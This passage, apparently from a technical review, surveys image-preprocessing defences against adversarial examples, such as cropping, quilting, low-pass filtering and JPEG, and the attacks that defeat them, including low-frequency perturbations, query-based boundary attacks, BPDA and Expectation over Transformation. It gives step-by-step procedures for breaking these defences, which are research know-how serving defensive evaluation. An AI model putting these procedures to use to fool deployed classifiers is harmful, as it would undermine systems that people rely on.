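- **Cropping and rescaling.** The system cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size, classifies them all and averages the predictions. This moves and stretches the perturbation, which the attacker had fitted to particular positions.
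- **Total variation minimisation.** The system keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from them, aiming for as little variation between neighbours as possible.
- **Image quilting.** The system rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, which it takes from a library of a million patches from clean photographs. For each location it finds the library patches closest to the original, picks one, and cuts the overlaps so that the seams don't show.

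In the second method, if $M$ is 1 for the pixels that the system keeps and 0 for the rest, it looks for the image $z$ that minimises

$$\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term keeps $z$ close to the input $x$ at the retained pixels. The second term, the total variation, penalises fine detail, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image.

Guo and colleagues argue that quilting should be especially safe because the finished image contains no pixels that the attacker has touched. But the attacker's pixels still determine which patches count as closest, so an attacker can try to influence which patches are chosen. A perturbation that does this still affects the finished image, even though every pixel in it is clean.

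The group attacked the network with FGSM, I-FGSM, DeepFool and the $\ell_2$ version of C&W. For an image whose original label is $y$, C&W minimises

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \lambda_f \max\left(-\kappa,\; Z(x')_y - \max_{k \neq y} Z(x')_k\right),$$

where $Z(x')_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. Once a wrong class leads by the margin $\kappa$, the second term stops falling and the attack only tries to shrink the perturbation. Guo and colleagues set $\kappa = 0$, so the result lies right at the edge of the wrong class. They then multiplied the perturbation by a constant to make it stronger. This pushes the image further in the same direction, but that direction is the best one for the network without a filter.

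Without a defence, the attacks fooled the network nearly every time. Against an attacker who had the weights but didn't know about the transformation, averaging predictions over crops restored accuracy to 40–60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting restored it to 30–40%. The ceiling was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images. Cropping had an advantage because the network was trained on random crops but not on quilted images.

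The group therefore trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same attacked images as before. Accuracy rose sharply. With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 classified about 65% of attacked images correctly, compared with 70% of clean ones. An ensemble of all three methods on a larger network reached about 71%.

In that test, the attacker did not have the retrained weights or know about quilting. The group then gave the attacker the weights but still not the transformation. The table compares the two results for quilting with a ResNet-50 attacked with perturbations whose $\ell_2$ length averaged 6% of the image's.

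| Attack | Computed on the ordinary network | Computed on the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| I-FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% |
| C&W | 64.1% | 30.5% |

The perturbations were the same size in both columns. Accuracy under the three stronger attacks fell by about half because the attacker knew one more thing about the system. The attacker still didn't know about the quilting, so even the accuracies in the second column are upper limits. JPEG and bit-depth reduction did worse in this test, and the group called them weak defences.

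Guo and colleagues also compared their methods with ensemble adversarial training, in which a network trains on FGSM perturbations computed against several other networks. That network had 69.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 5.1% under I-FGSM and 1.8% under DeepFool, while cropping reached 43.9% under I-FGSM and 44.9% under DeepFool. The comparison is uneven because, as they acknowledge, the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of each transformed system.

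Guo and colleagues' main claim was that a transformation should be both non-differentiable and random to be strong against attackers with more knowledge. They thought a median filter would be easy to evade because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Total variation minimisation requires solving an optimisation problem, and quilting chooses patches from a list, so an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through either. Both also involve random choices, so the attacker needs a perturbation that works for nearly every draw, not just one.

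This is a reasonable argument that the usual attack code will fail, but it doesn't show that no effective perturbation exists. A perturbation can work even if it is hard to find by differentiation. The group left attacks designed for their transformations to future work, and other researchers soon defeated the defences with such attacks.

### A direct test of low-pass filtering

Shaham and colleagues give the most direct evidence on low-pass filters. They used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and a trained Inception-v3 network, without retraining it. At the network's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, their filter keeps the frequencies within a radius of 65, about 15% of the total. If a perturbation were spread evenly over the spectrum, the filter would reduce its $\ell_2$ size to about 39%.

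The tests compared the filter with JPEG at quality 23 and several other methods. One was soft-thresholding, which breaks the image into wavelets (short, localised waves), moves each wavelet's coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount $t$, and sets any coefficient with magnitude below $t$ to zero. Unlike a low-pass filter, it can keep a sharp edge while removing faint texture at the same frequency. Another method used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the 36 patterns that explain most of the variation within each image.

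| Defence | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1% |
| JPEG | 88.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% |
| PCA | 79.6% |

When the attacker had the network's gradients but didn't know about the defence, JPEG generally did at least as well as the other defences against FGSM, I-FGSM and C&W. Soft-thresholding and a patch-based version of PCA did better only against large FGSM perturbations. The low-pass filter was worse than JPEG on clean images and generally on attacked ones too, probably because the strong high-frequency coefficients that JPEG keeps often belong to real edges, which the low-pass filter's fixed circle removes along with the noise.

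The researchers chose the settings of every defence, including the radius of 65, to maximise accuracy against this unaware attacker. In this test, that tuning makes the results a good guide to what each method can do, but it also favours the defences.

They also ran a transfer attack, testing perturbations computed on Inception-v3 against Inception-v4. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length below 8% of the image's did only modest damage, and none of the defences helped against them. The low-pass filter did poorly against larger perturbations too, and it lowered clean accuracy from 96.7% to 89.0%. When an attack barely works, a filter can easily lose more accuracy than it restores.

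Shaham and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. They used the filtered gradient attack and BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces it with a simple function when computing gradients. Here that function was the identity, which treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged. JPEG again performed best under both attacks.

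These attacks were weak because each took a single FGSM step. A single step relies on the gradient at the starting image staying accurate across the whole budget, and the group tested budgets of up to 0.09, or 23/255. A deep network's gradient can change a lot over that distance, so PGD might well have succeeded where FGSM failed, as it did against the Mądry network that withstood FGSM.

JPEG may also have had an unfair advantage in the comparison. For a linear filter, filtering the gradient is close to what the chain rule requires. For JPEG, the group compressed the gradient as if it were an image, which doesn't give JPEG's derivative. So the result may show only that JPEG is harder to differentiate than a low-pass filter, not that it is harder to beat.

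### Later filters

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023), in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*, used plain Gaussian blur. They trained networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred images so that blurring at test time would reduce accuracy less. They added FGSM perturbations to the test images, blurred the results and classified them. On Natural Images, a set of about 6,900 photographs in eight classes, a small network's accuracy rose from 21% to 91% under an attack of 5% of the brightness range (about 13/255). On ImageNet, a larger network's accuracy rose from 48% to 72% under an attack of 20%.

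The researchers tested only FGSM and computed it without the blur. The attack also seems to have been unusually weak. With perturbations of 15% of the brightness range (38/255), the ImageNet network still had 70% accuracy without a filter. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, FGSM at about 2/255 reduced a different ImageNet network to 1% accuracy. Whatever the reason for the difference, an attack is a poor test of a filter if an unfiltered network still classifies most of the attacked images correctly.

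Ziyadinov and Tereshonok show that widening the blur distorts a perturbation faster than it distorts the image. This explains why blur helps against a perturbation designed without blur in mind. But an attacker who expects blur would choose a smooth perturbation, which blur distorts only about as much as the image. The researchers accept that their method may fail against low-frequency attacks, and they leave PGD and C&W to future work.

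Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a filter modelled on the retina, where electrical connections called gap junctions link neighbouring light-sensitive cells. Each pixel becomes a cell with a voltage $V_i$ that changes according to

$$c_m\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{gap}(V_j - V_i) + I_i^{photo}.$$

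The first term on the right represents charge leaking away, the sum represents current flowing between neighbouring cells, and the last term is the input from the pixel. The current makes neighbouring voltages more alike, which blurs the image. The filter simulates 300 milliseconds of this, records each cell's peak voltage, rescales the results, and passes them to an ordinary network trained on filtered images.

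On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, three networks with this filter had 44% to 68% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03, compared with about 10% for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. When the group also added random black and white pixels to the training images, accuracy rose to between 69% and 85%. Without an attack, the networks' accuracy was about 89%.

The group followed Guo's procedure and computed the attacks without the filter, so the attacker took gradients at raw images, which the network had never seen in training. With the noisy training, a ResNet-50 was 76% accurate under FGSM with a budget of 0.015 but 83% accurate under PGD with twice the budget. This is odd, because PGD is the stronger attack and a larger budget should let it do more damage. The PGD steps were probably fitting the perturbation more and more closely to the network without the filter, which was not the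 system tested.

Yue and colleagues also tested their filter against attacks that could use its gradients. They rewrote it as a 600-step neural network through which gradients can pass, then attacked it with FGSM and PGD. Both attacks succeeded, and the benefit of the filter disappeared. They conclude that the filter had probably been hiding the true gradient. They add that a real retina receives no feedback from the visual cortex, and suggest that this protects it in the same way. The comparison should give a defender little reassurance, because an attacker with a copy of the software can still compute the gradient.

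In *Improving Robustness with Image Filtering*, Terzi, Carletti and Susto (2021) tested their filter against an attacker who knew about it. The filter merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour into flat patches, which removes texture and leaves an image of a few hundred regions. They attacked it using BPDA, with the identity function replacing the filter when computing gradients, for 50 rounds of 20 PGD steps each. With the filter at a medium setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% on clean images, 73% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, 50% at a budget of 2, and 4% at a budget of 4. On ImageNet, the same setting reduced clean accuracy to 44%.

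This attack is much stronger than the ones in the other filter studies, and it shows how protection declines as the budget grows. The figures are still upper limits, because the identity is a crude approximation of a filter that replaces whole regions with a single colour. A better approximation might lower them further.

Tests against unaware attackers show whether a filter stops attacks already in circulation. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes an attack that adds one fixed noise pattern to every microscope image to mislead models that analyse tissue samples. A low-pass filter restored the models' accuracy against the standard pattern, so a hospital could use one to block that pattern for as long as attackers kept using it. The test did not measure how the filter would perform against a new pattern designed to pass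 through it. The filter also blurred the images to a degree that the researchers considered clinically unacceptable.

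## Tests against smooth perturbations made without access to the filter

An attacker who has never seen a particular defence can still guess that it removes fine detail, because most preprocessing defences do. The attacker can easily remove high frequencies from the perturbation while computing it, and whatever remains within a low-pass filter's passband goes through intact.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked the four leading defences from a public competition, all of which alter the image before classifying it.

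### The competition defences

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images. The limit on how much an attack could change each pixel value ranged from 4 to 16 on the 0–255 scale.

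A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), and the attacks could not interact with the defences. With 156 attacks, one that fooled a defence on every image would have lowered its score by less than a percentage point. The ranking therefore showed which defences stopped the usual attacks, but gave little information about the worst case.

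The top four defences used these preprocessors:

1. A trained denoiser, which is a network that outputs a cleaned image. Its training minimised the difference between the classifier's outputs on the clean image and on the denoised one. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that it won first place among 107 teams, after training on 14 kinds of attack at a budget of 16/255.
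2. Random resizing and padding, which changes the image's scale and position on every run.
3. Random-looking geometric changes: shear, shift, zoom and rotation.
4. Median smoothing.

The denoiser and the median filter are meant to remove the perturbation, while the other two move it out of alignment with the network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which introduced random resizing, also tested padding images by a single pixel, which allows just four positions. It found that multi-step attacks computed for one position worked much less well at the others.

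Misalignment should do less harm to a smooth perturbation. A shift of two pixels exactly reverses a pattern that repeats every four pixels, so the shifted pattern cancels the original. The same shift barely affects a pattern that repeats every 50 pixels, which keeps about 97% of its overlap with the original. (An attacker who knows about the random resizing can also average gradients over many draws.)

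Kurakin and colleagues concluded that preprocessing fails against attackers who know about it but can work in practice against those who don't, citing the winning denoiser as evidence. They warned in a footnote that perturbations may look like high-frequency noise because people notice those components most, and that blurring often reveals a substantial low-frequency part.

### Four frequency masks

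Earlier attacks had done well with smooth perturbations. One that blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter at each step won a similar competition in 2018. These attacks might have succeeded because the perturbations were smooth, or because restricting an attack to low frequencies leaves it fewer patterns to search through. Sharma's group designed their experiment to separate the two explanations.

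They apply a mask $M$ of zeros and ones to the cosine coefficients of the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}\left(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\right).$$

The attack then follows the gradient of $L(x + \mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta), y)$ with respect to $\delta$. The group also masks the finished perturbation to remove any forbidden frequencies added by taking signs during the attack.

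For an image 299 pixels wide, each colour channel has 299 × 299 = 89,401 coefficients. Every mask keeps the same number of them, $n^2$, and differs only in which ones. With $n = 128$ that is 16,384 coefficients, or 18.3%:

- The low mask keeps the 128 by 128 block of lowest frequencies.
- The high mask deletes roughly the lowest 270 by 270 block and keeps the rest.
- The middle mask keeps a band between a block of about 191 by 191 and one of about 230 by 230, so it deletes equally many coefficients below and above.
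- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns of coefficients. The group averaged its results over three draws.

If a smaller search space were the reason for the success, all four masks should help about equally.

At $n = 128$, the "low" mask still allows fairly fine patterns, the finest of which repeats about every five pixels. That is close to the limit of the low-pass filter that Shaham and colleagues tested on images of the same size, whose passband had a radius of 65 cycles per image. Roughly four fifths of the coefficients in the low mask fall inside that passband. Sharma's group did not test a plain low-pass filter, but such a filter would let most of their perturbation through.

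Sharma's group used the momentum iterative method, a variant of iterated FGSM that steps along a running sum of past gradients, which makes the perturbation depend less on quirks of the network that produced it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that the method's inventors won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition with it. Sharma's group attacked 1,000 images at 16/255, using either one step or ten. They also ran targeted attacks, which aim for one specified wrong label, at 32/255.

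### What the preprocessors stopped

In the competition, all four preprocessors fed groups of classifiers that included the same adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues placed each preprocessor in front of that network alone, which shows what each preprocessor adds.

The table gives the success rates of ten-step transfer attacks, so higher numbers are worse for the defender. The attacker computes the perturbation on three ordinary networks or on three adversarially trained ones, either with all frequencies or with the low mask at $n = 128$.

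| Target | Ordinary sources, all frequencies | Ordinary sources, low only | Adversarially trained sources, all frequencies | Adversarially trained sources, low only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70% | 65% | 19% | 62% |
| Adversarially trained network | 18% | 46% | 13% | 60% |
| … with trained denoiser | 21% | 48% | 5.8% | 60% |
| … with random resizing and padding | 20% | 43% | 13% | 55% |
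| … with geometric changes | 20% | 46% | 16% | 54% |
| … with median smoothing | 24% | 43% | 18% | 59% |

The winning denoiser cut the success rate of the unrestricted attack from adversarially trained sources from 13% to 5.8%. It made no difference against the low-frequency attack. The group also used two single-network sources. Averaged over all four sources, the denoiser lowered the success rate of unrestricted attacks from about 12% to 10% and left that of low-frequency attacks at 40%.

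The other three preprocessors did slightly better, lowering the 60% by one to six points. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the study, published a summary stating that the four defences "provide no robustness benefit" against low-frequency perturbations. This is accurate for the denoiser but slightly exaggerated for the other three.

However, most of the increase in the table comes from the classifier. The success rate against the adversarially trained network rose from 13% to 60% even without a preprocessor, because its training had mostly protected it outside the low frequencies. Sharma's group leave open whether low frequencies are inherently harder to defend or whether the attacks used in training rarely produced low-frequency perturbations. Either way, the preprocessors failed at the low frequencies, where the network itself was weak.

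The group also tried an unaware attacker, who has access to the adversarially trained network. Low-frequency perturbations again did far better than unrestricted ones against the four defences. With the low mask, the attack succeeded as often against the network with the winning denoiser as against the network alone, even when it had to make the network output one particular label out of 1,000.

In the group's main comparisons, the low mask beat the high, middle and random masks. Two cruder ways of smoothing the perturbation, a Gaussian blur and shrinking followed by enlarging, showed the same trends as the low mask. This is strong evidence that the gain comes from smoothness rather than the size of the search space. But smoothness didn't help targeted transfer attacks on the defended networks, which seldom succeeded in any form.

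A likely reason the denoiser failed is that it had little opportunity in training to learn what smooth perturbations look like. It was trained on 14 kinds of attack, most of which were iterative attacks on groups of networks, with nothing to make the perturbations smooth. Training it on smooth perturbations might have helped, but Sharma's group did not try this.

### Limits of the result

Sharma and colleagues found that, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, low-frequency perturbations with $n$ of 128 or less were perceptible, while unrestricted ones were not. The same budget thus allows more visible changes at low frequencies, though a viewer would still name the same object. They suggest that a network relying on low frequencies might resist imperceptible perturbations without adversarial training.

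In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the C&W attack to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 of an image's 150,528 coefficients. The attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every image. Restricting the attack raised the typical change per pixel value from about 1.3/255 to 2.1/255, but the researchers describe the perturbations as imperceptible. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of images with 588 coefficients and on 56% with 147.

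That network was trained on sharp images, so a network trained only on low frequencies could behave differently. But the low-pass filter that Yin's group used on ImageNet would let through nearly all of the 2,352-coefficient perturbation. Smooth perturbations smaller than 16/255 can also work.

Sharma's group also found no advantage for smoothness when neither network had a defence. In the table, the low-frequency mask reduced transfer from ordinary sources to the ordinary network from 70% to 65%. It also weakened a direct attack that used that network's own gradients. The case against filters still holds, because wrongly expecting a filter reduces an attacker's success only slightly. Smoothness did make perturbations from adversarially trained sources far more effective on the ordinary network (62%, up from 19%).

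The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. The group attacked an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, keeping fewer and fewer of the 32 by 32 coefficients. The success rate of a direct attack fell steadily, from 54.6% with all the coefficients to 46.4% with the lowest 16 by 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. The group suggests this is because such small images lack a rich enough spectrum.

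That experiment used no preprocessor, so it concerns adversarial training, not filtering. Limiting the perturbation to a quarter of the coefficients preserved 85% of the attack's success. On small images, smooth perturbations were therefore less effective than others against this network, but not by much, and an attacker facing a filter might well accept the difference.

### Searching for smooth perturbations by querying

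Some attackers can submit images to a system and see its answers. They don't have the weights or the filter's code, but every image they submit passes through the filter before it is classified, so they can learn which perturbations still fool the classifier.

The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image the system already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the photograph under attack. At each step it tries a random sideways change and a small move towards the photograph, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Most random changes are useless, so the attack needs many queries.

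Guo, Frank and Weinberger draw the random changes only from low cosine frequencies. They had first measured how often random noise changes the label a ResNet-50 assigns. Noise from the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction changed it most often, and unrestricted noise least often. Because the best range varies between images, their attack starts with several ranges in parallel and repeatedly drops the least successful half.

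On an undefended network, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 for a second attack, which estimates gradients from the system's scores and aims for a chosen label.

They then put JPEG compression at quality 75, or rounding to three bits, in front of the network. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version reached a typical change of about 8/255 per pixel value after 30,000 queries, without using any information about which transformation was in place. The ordinary attack probably stalled because compression and rounding erased or scrambled its small, fine changes, so the network's answers didn't show which changes helped.

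Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, had the same idea and took their random changes from Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern. They chose it because the leading 2017 defences were built to remove or disrupt high-frequency noise. In targeted attacks on an undefended Inception-v3, with 15,000 queries per image, Perlin noise raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. The rate reached 85% when they also concentrated the changes where the two images differed most and used another network's gradients to guide them.

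The same researchers entered a 2018 competition in which attackers had 1,000 queries per image. As a dummy entry, they guessed at random around each photograph. The median $\ell_2$ size of the smallest successful perturbation against the five most robust models was 11.15 with ordinary noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise, which is smooth. Guessing with Perlin noise was enough for a top-ten place among untargeted attacks. Most of the five models used ensemble adversarial training and none was known to use a denoiser, so this result supports Sharma's finding about adversarially trained networks more than the one about preprocessors.

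### SmoothFool

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, look for the smallest perturbation of a chosen smoothness. Their method repeats four steps until the label changes:

1. DeepFool finds a nearby point $x_p$ on the boundary where the label changes.
2. The gradients there give the direction $w$ that crosses the boundary most directly.
3. A Gaussian blur $g$ smooths this direction into $\tilde w = g * w$.
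4. The attack moves the image along $\tilde w$ far enough to reach the boundary, treating it as flat:

$$r = \frac{w^\top (x_p - x)}{w^\top \tilde w}\,\tilde w.$$

The smoothed direction crosses the boundary at an angle, so a larger change to the image is needed to reach it. If blurring removes most of $w$, the denominator is small and the perturbation $r$ becomes large. Clipping pixel values to the valid range would create sharp edges, so the method spreads each correction over neighbouring pixels.

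The group tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 behind each of two defences that the attacker knew nothing about. The first was the same type of denoiser as the competition winner. An ordinary iterative attack fooled this system 9.3% of the time, while smooth perturbations fooled it 43.7% to 66.2% of the time, with smoother ones succeeding more often. The second defence was MagNet, which passes images through a network trained to reproduce natural ones. The ordinary attack fooled this system 10.7% of the time, and smooth perturbations fooled it up to 65.5% of the time.

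These gaps are larger than a fair comparison would give, because the smooth perturbations had no fixed size limit. On this network, even moderately smooth ones were nearly eight times as large as DeepFool's in $\ell_2$ norm. The lack of a limit also explains why the results don't contradict Sharma's on CIFAR-10, where every perturbation had to stay within 8/255. These results do show that the two defences performed badly against large smooth perturbations.

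The widest blur was as wide as the image and made the perturbation close to a uniform tint. That perturbation still fooled at least one of the CIFAR-10 networks on half the images. A tint, like uniform brightening, passes through any low-pass filter.

On ImageNet, Dabouei and colleagues scaled all perturbations to a maximum pixel change of 16/255 and found that smoothness helped them transfer between undefended networks. When perturbations made on VGG16 were tested on ResNet-101, for example, smoothness raised the success rate from 12.6% to 20.7%. Sharma's group had found that smoothness slightly reduced transfer. The difference is probably due to the baselines. Sharma's group compared against an attack designed to transfer, while Dabouei's group compared against a minimal perturbation scaled up until its largest pixel change reached the limit. If a few pixels dominate such a perturbation,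 most of the image hardly changes, whereas a smooth perturbation spreads the change more evenly.

### A filter as the attack

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, used a small filter to cause misclassification. They convolve the image $x$ with a 3 by 3 kernel $k$ and add the result to the image:

$$x' = x + x * k.$$

A defender's blur has the same form. On a single row of pixels, blurring with $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ is the same as adding the image's convolution with $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$. Warnecke and Rieck, however, choose the weights to raise a network's loss over a set of training images, with a penalty on large weights. Once the weights are chosen, the attack needs no gradients or queries, and the same kernels can be applied to every image.

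The researchers give two ranges, 30–80% and 45–94%, for the share of labels that 3 by 3 filters changed across three ImageNet networks. Filters optimised on one network also worked on the others, usually with little loss at the stronger setting. That setting typically changes each pixel value by about 25/255, well above the usual limits on perturbation size, although the researchers consider the changes hardly noticeable.

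These perturbations are not smooth. The weights of one kernel for a ResNet-50 nearly cancel over a uniform area, and the kernel responds about 60 times as strongly to a one-pixel checkerboard. It resembles a standard edge detector and changes the strength of fine detail already in the photograph. With a larger kernel and a weaker setting, 39% of the successful attacks on the ResNet-50 produced the label "window screen".

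A low-pass filter would probably remove much of this perturbation, though Warnecke and Rieck did not test one. Their result still matters to a defender because one small convolution, applied to every photograph, can change a large share of a network's labels. Blurring also caused errors, but fewer than the optimised kernels did for the same amount of change to the image.

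## Tests against attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has a copy of the defence can run it on their own computer, see what it removes, and search for a perturbation that still causes an error. If the defence is a blur, they can use the chain rule to compute the gradient. JPEG compression, rounding and random cropping are harder to attack this way because the gradient is missing or unreliable, and for several years this made such defences look much stronger than they were.

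### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail

After four-bit rounding, a very small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the classifier. The derivative is zero at nearly every pixel value, so PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change can shift the rounded value by a whole step, and the right combination of these shifts can still change the label.

Randomness also interferes with gradient-based attacks. If a defence crops each image at a random position, an attacker can compute the gradient for one crop, but the resulting perturbation may work only on that crop, and the defence will probably choose a different one next time.

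Researchers call a defence's lack of useful gradients gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes masking inevitable, and they describe three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as with rounding.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary with the defence's random choices.
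- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs many computations in sequence. The derivative is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become uselessly large.

Gradient masking can also occur without rounding, randomness or long computations. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a remarkable degree of masking in classifiers with a fully differentiable convolutional front end. An attacker can compute the gradient of such a classifier, but following it may not cause a misclassification.

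### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Let $g$ be the transformation and $L(z)$ the loss when the classifier receives the image $z$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\left[L(g(x))\right] = J_g(x)^\top\,(\nabla L)(g(x)),$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The second factor causes no trouble, because the classifier is an ordinary network. Only $J_g$ is missing or useless. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real $g$ forwards, but replaces $J_g$ with the derivatives of a similar, differentiable function $h$ when computing gradients:

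$$\nabla_x\left[L(g(x))\right] \approx J_h(x)^\top\,(\nabla L)(g(x)).$$

Most preprocessing defences are supposed to return an image that looks like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest choice is then $h(x) = x$, whose derivative matrix is the identity:

$$\nabla_x\left[L(g(x))\right] \approx (\nabla L)(g(x)).$$

The attacker transforms the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original pixels.

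Four-bit rounding has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, but using a slope of 1 matches its average. Rounding never moves a value by more than 8.5, so as the input climbs from 0 to 255, the output climbs over the same range in steps. More generally, if $g$ never moves a value by more than $\eta$, the changes in its input and output differ by at most $2\eta$. For a single pixel and a small budget, that error can be as large as the perturbation. But the classifier responds to thousands of pixels together, and because their starting values differ, the errors mostly cancel.

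BPDA has to use the real defence in the forward pass and its differentiable stand-in only in the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. BPDA often needs more steps than plain PGD because the approximate gradient is less accurate than a true one.

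The identity isn't always the best approximation to a filter's derivative. The exact derivative of a low-pass filter $P$ is $P$ itself, so an attacker who uses the identity instead computes a less accurate gradient.

### Expectation over Transformation

If the defence draws a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the attacker wants a perturbation that works for most draws. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore maximises the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

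$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x)).$$

The attacker needs to know the distribution from which the defence draws its transformations, but not which one it will draw next. The random error in an average over $k$ independent draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of the error from a single draw.

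Many defences are both random and non-differentiable. An attacker can combine the two methods with PGD:

1. Draw $k$ transformations from the defence's distribution.
2. Run the real defence on the current image with each of them.
3. Compute the classifier's gradient at each of the $k$ results, and carry it back to the pixels through the stand-in.
4. Average the $k$ gradients and take a step that raises the loss.
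5. Clip the image to the perturbation budget, and return to step 1 with new draws.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018. The designers had claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access, but had given no mathematical guarantees. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen.

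One of the seven was the set of transformations from Guo, Rana and colleagues, who had argued that a defence should be both random and non-differentiable. EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling. BPDA with the identity defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Total variation minimisation and image quilting required both methods. At the smallest perturbation size Guo's group had considered, the strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0%. It was also targeted, and it made the classifier give every image a wrong label that had been chosen at random beforehand.

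Another defence was random resizing and padding, which enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 331 and pads it to 331 by 331 at a random position. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers had attacked their own defence with a perturbation that worked for a small, fixed set of combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They called an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible.

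EOT samples a few new combinations at each step, without having to go through all of them, so the perturbation cannot become fitted to a fixed set. With a perturbation of about 8/255, it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and again produced the chosen label every time. Athalye and his co-authors counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image in all ten runs.

Thermometer encoding was the clearest case of a defence making a network less robust. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with this encoding had appeared to keep 50% accuracy at 8/255, but BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy had appeared to be 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The encoded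 network did worse because it had been trained against a weaker attack designed for the encoding and had not learned to resist BPDA.

The seven also included two defences that rebuild the image with a generative model, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. A variant for smaller perturbation budgets kept 15% at about 4/255, close to the figure its designers had reported after testing it properly.

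### Signs that an attack is failing

High accuracy may only mean that the evaluator's attack was poor. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five results that should make a reader suspicious:

- **A single step does more damage than many.** An iterative attack with full access should be at least as good as FGSM, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.
- **An attacker with less access does better.** An attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can. Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it. Its adversarially trained version had 80% accuracy under the attack with full access, but only 67% under a transfer attack.
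- **An unlimited attack sometimes fails.** With no budget, the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of something else, so the success rate should reach 100%.
- **Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget shouldn't beat a working gradient attack.
- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

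The first sign appeared when Suresh and colleagues tested their enlarged first layer. The list may not cover every case of masking, so a defence with none of the signs could still be weak.

For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random choice, so that the defence treats every image in the same way, and running the attack again. If the attack still fails and the designers attribute the robustness to randomness, the attack is probably broken. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and see whether the attack succeeds less often.

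### How much randomness contributes

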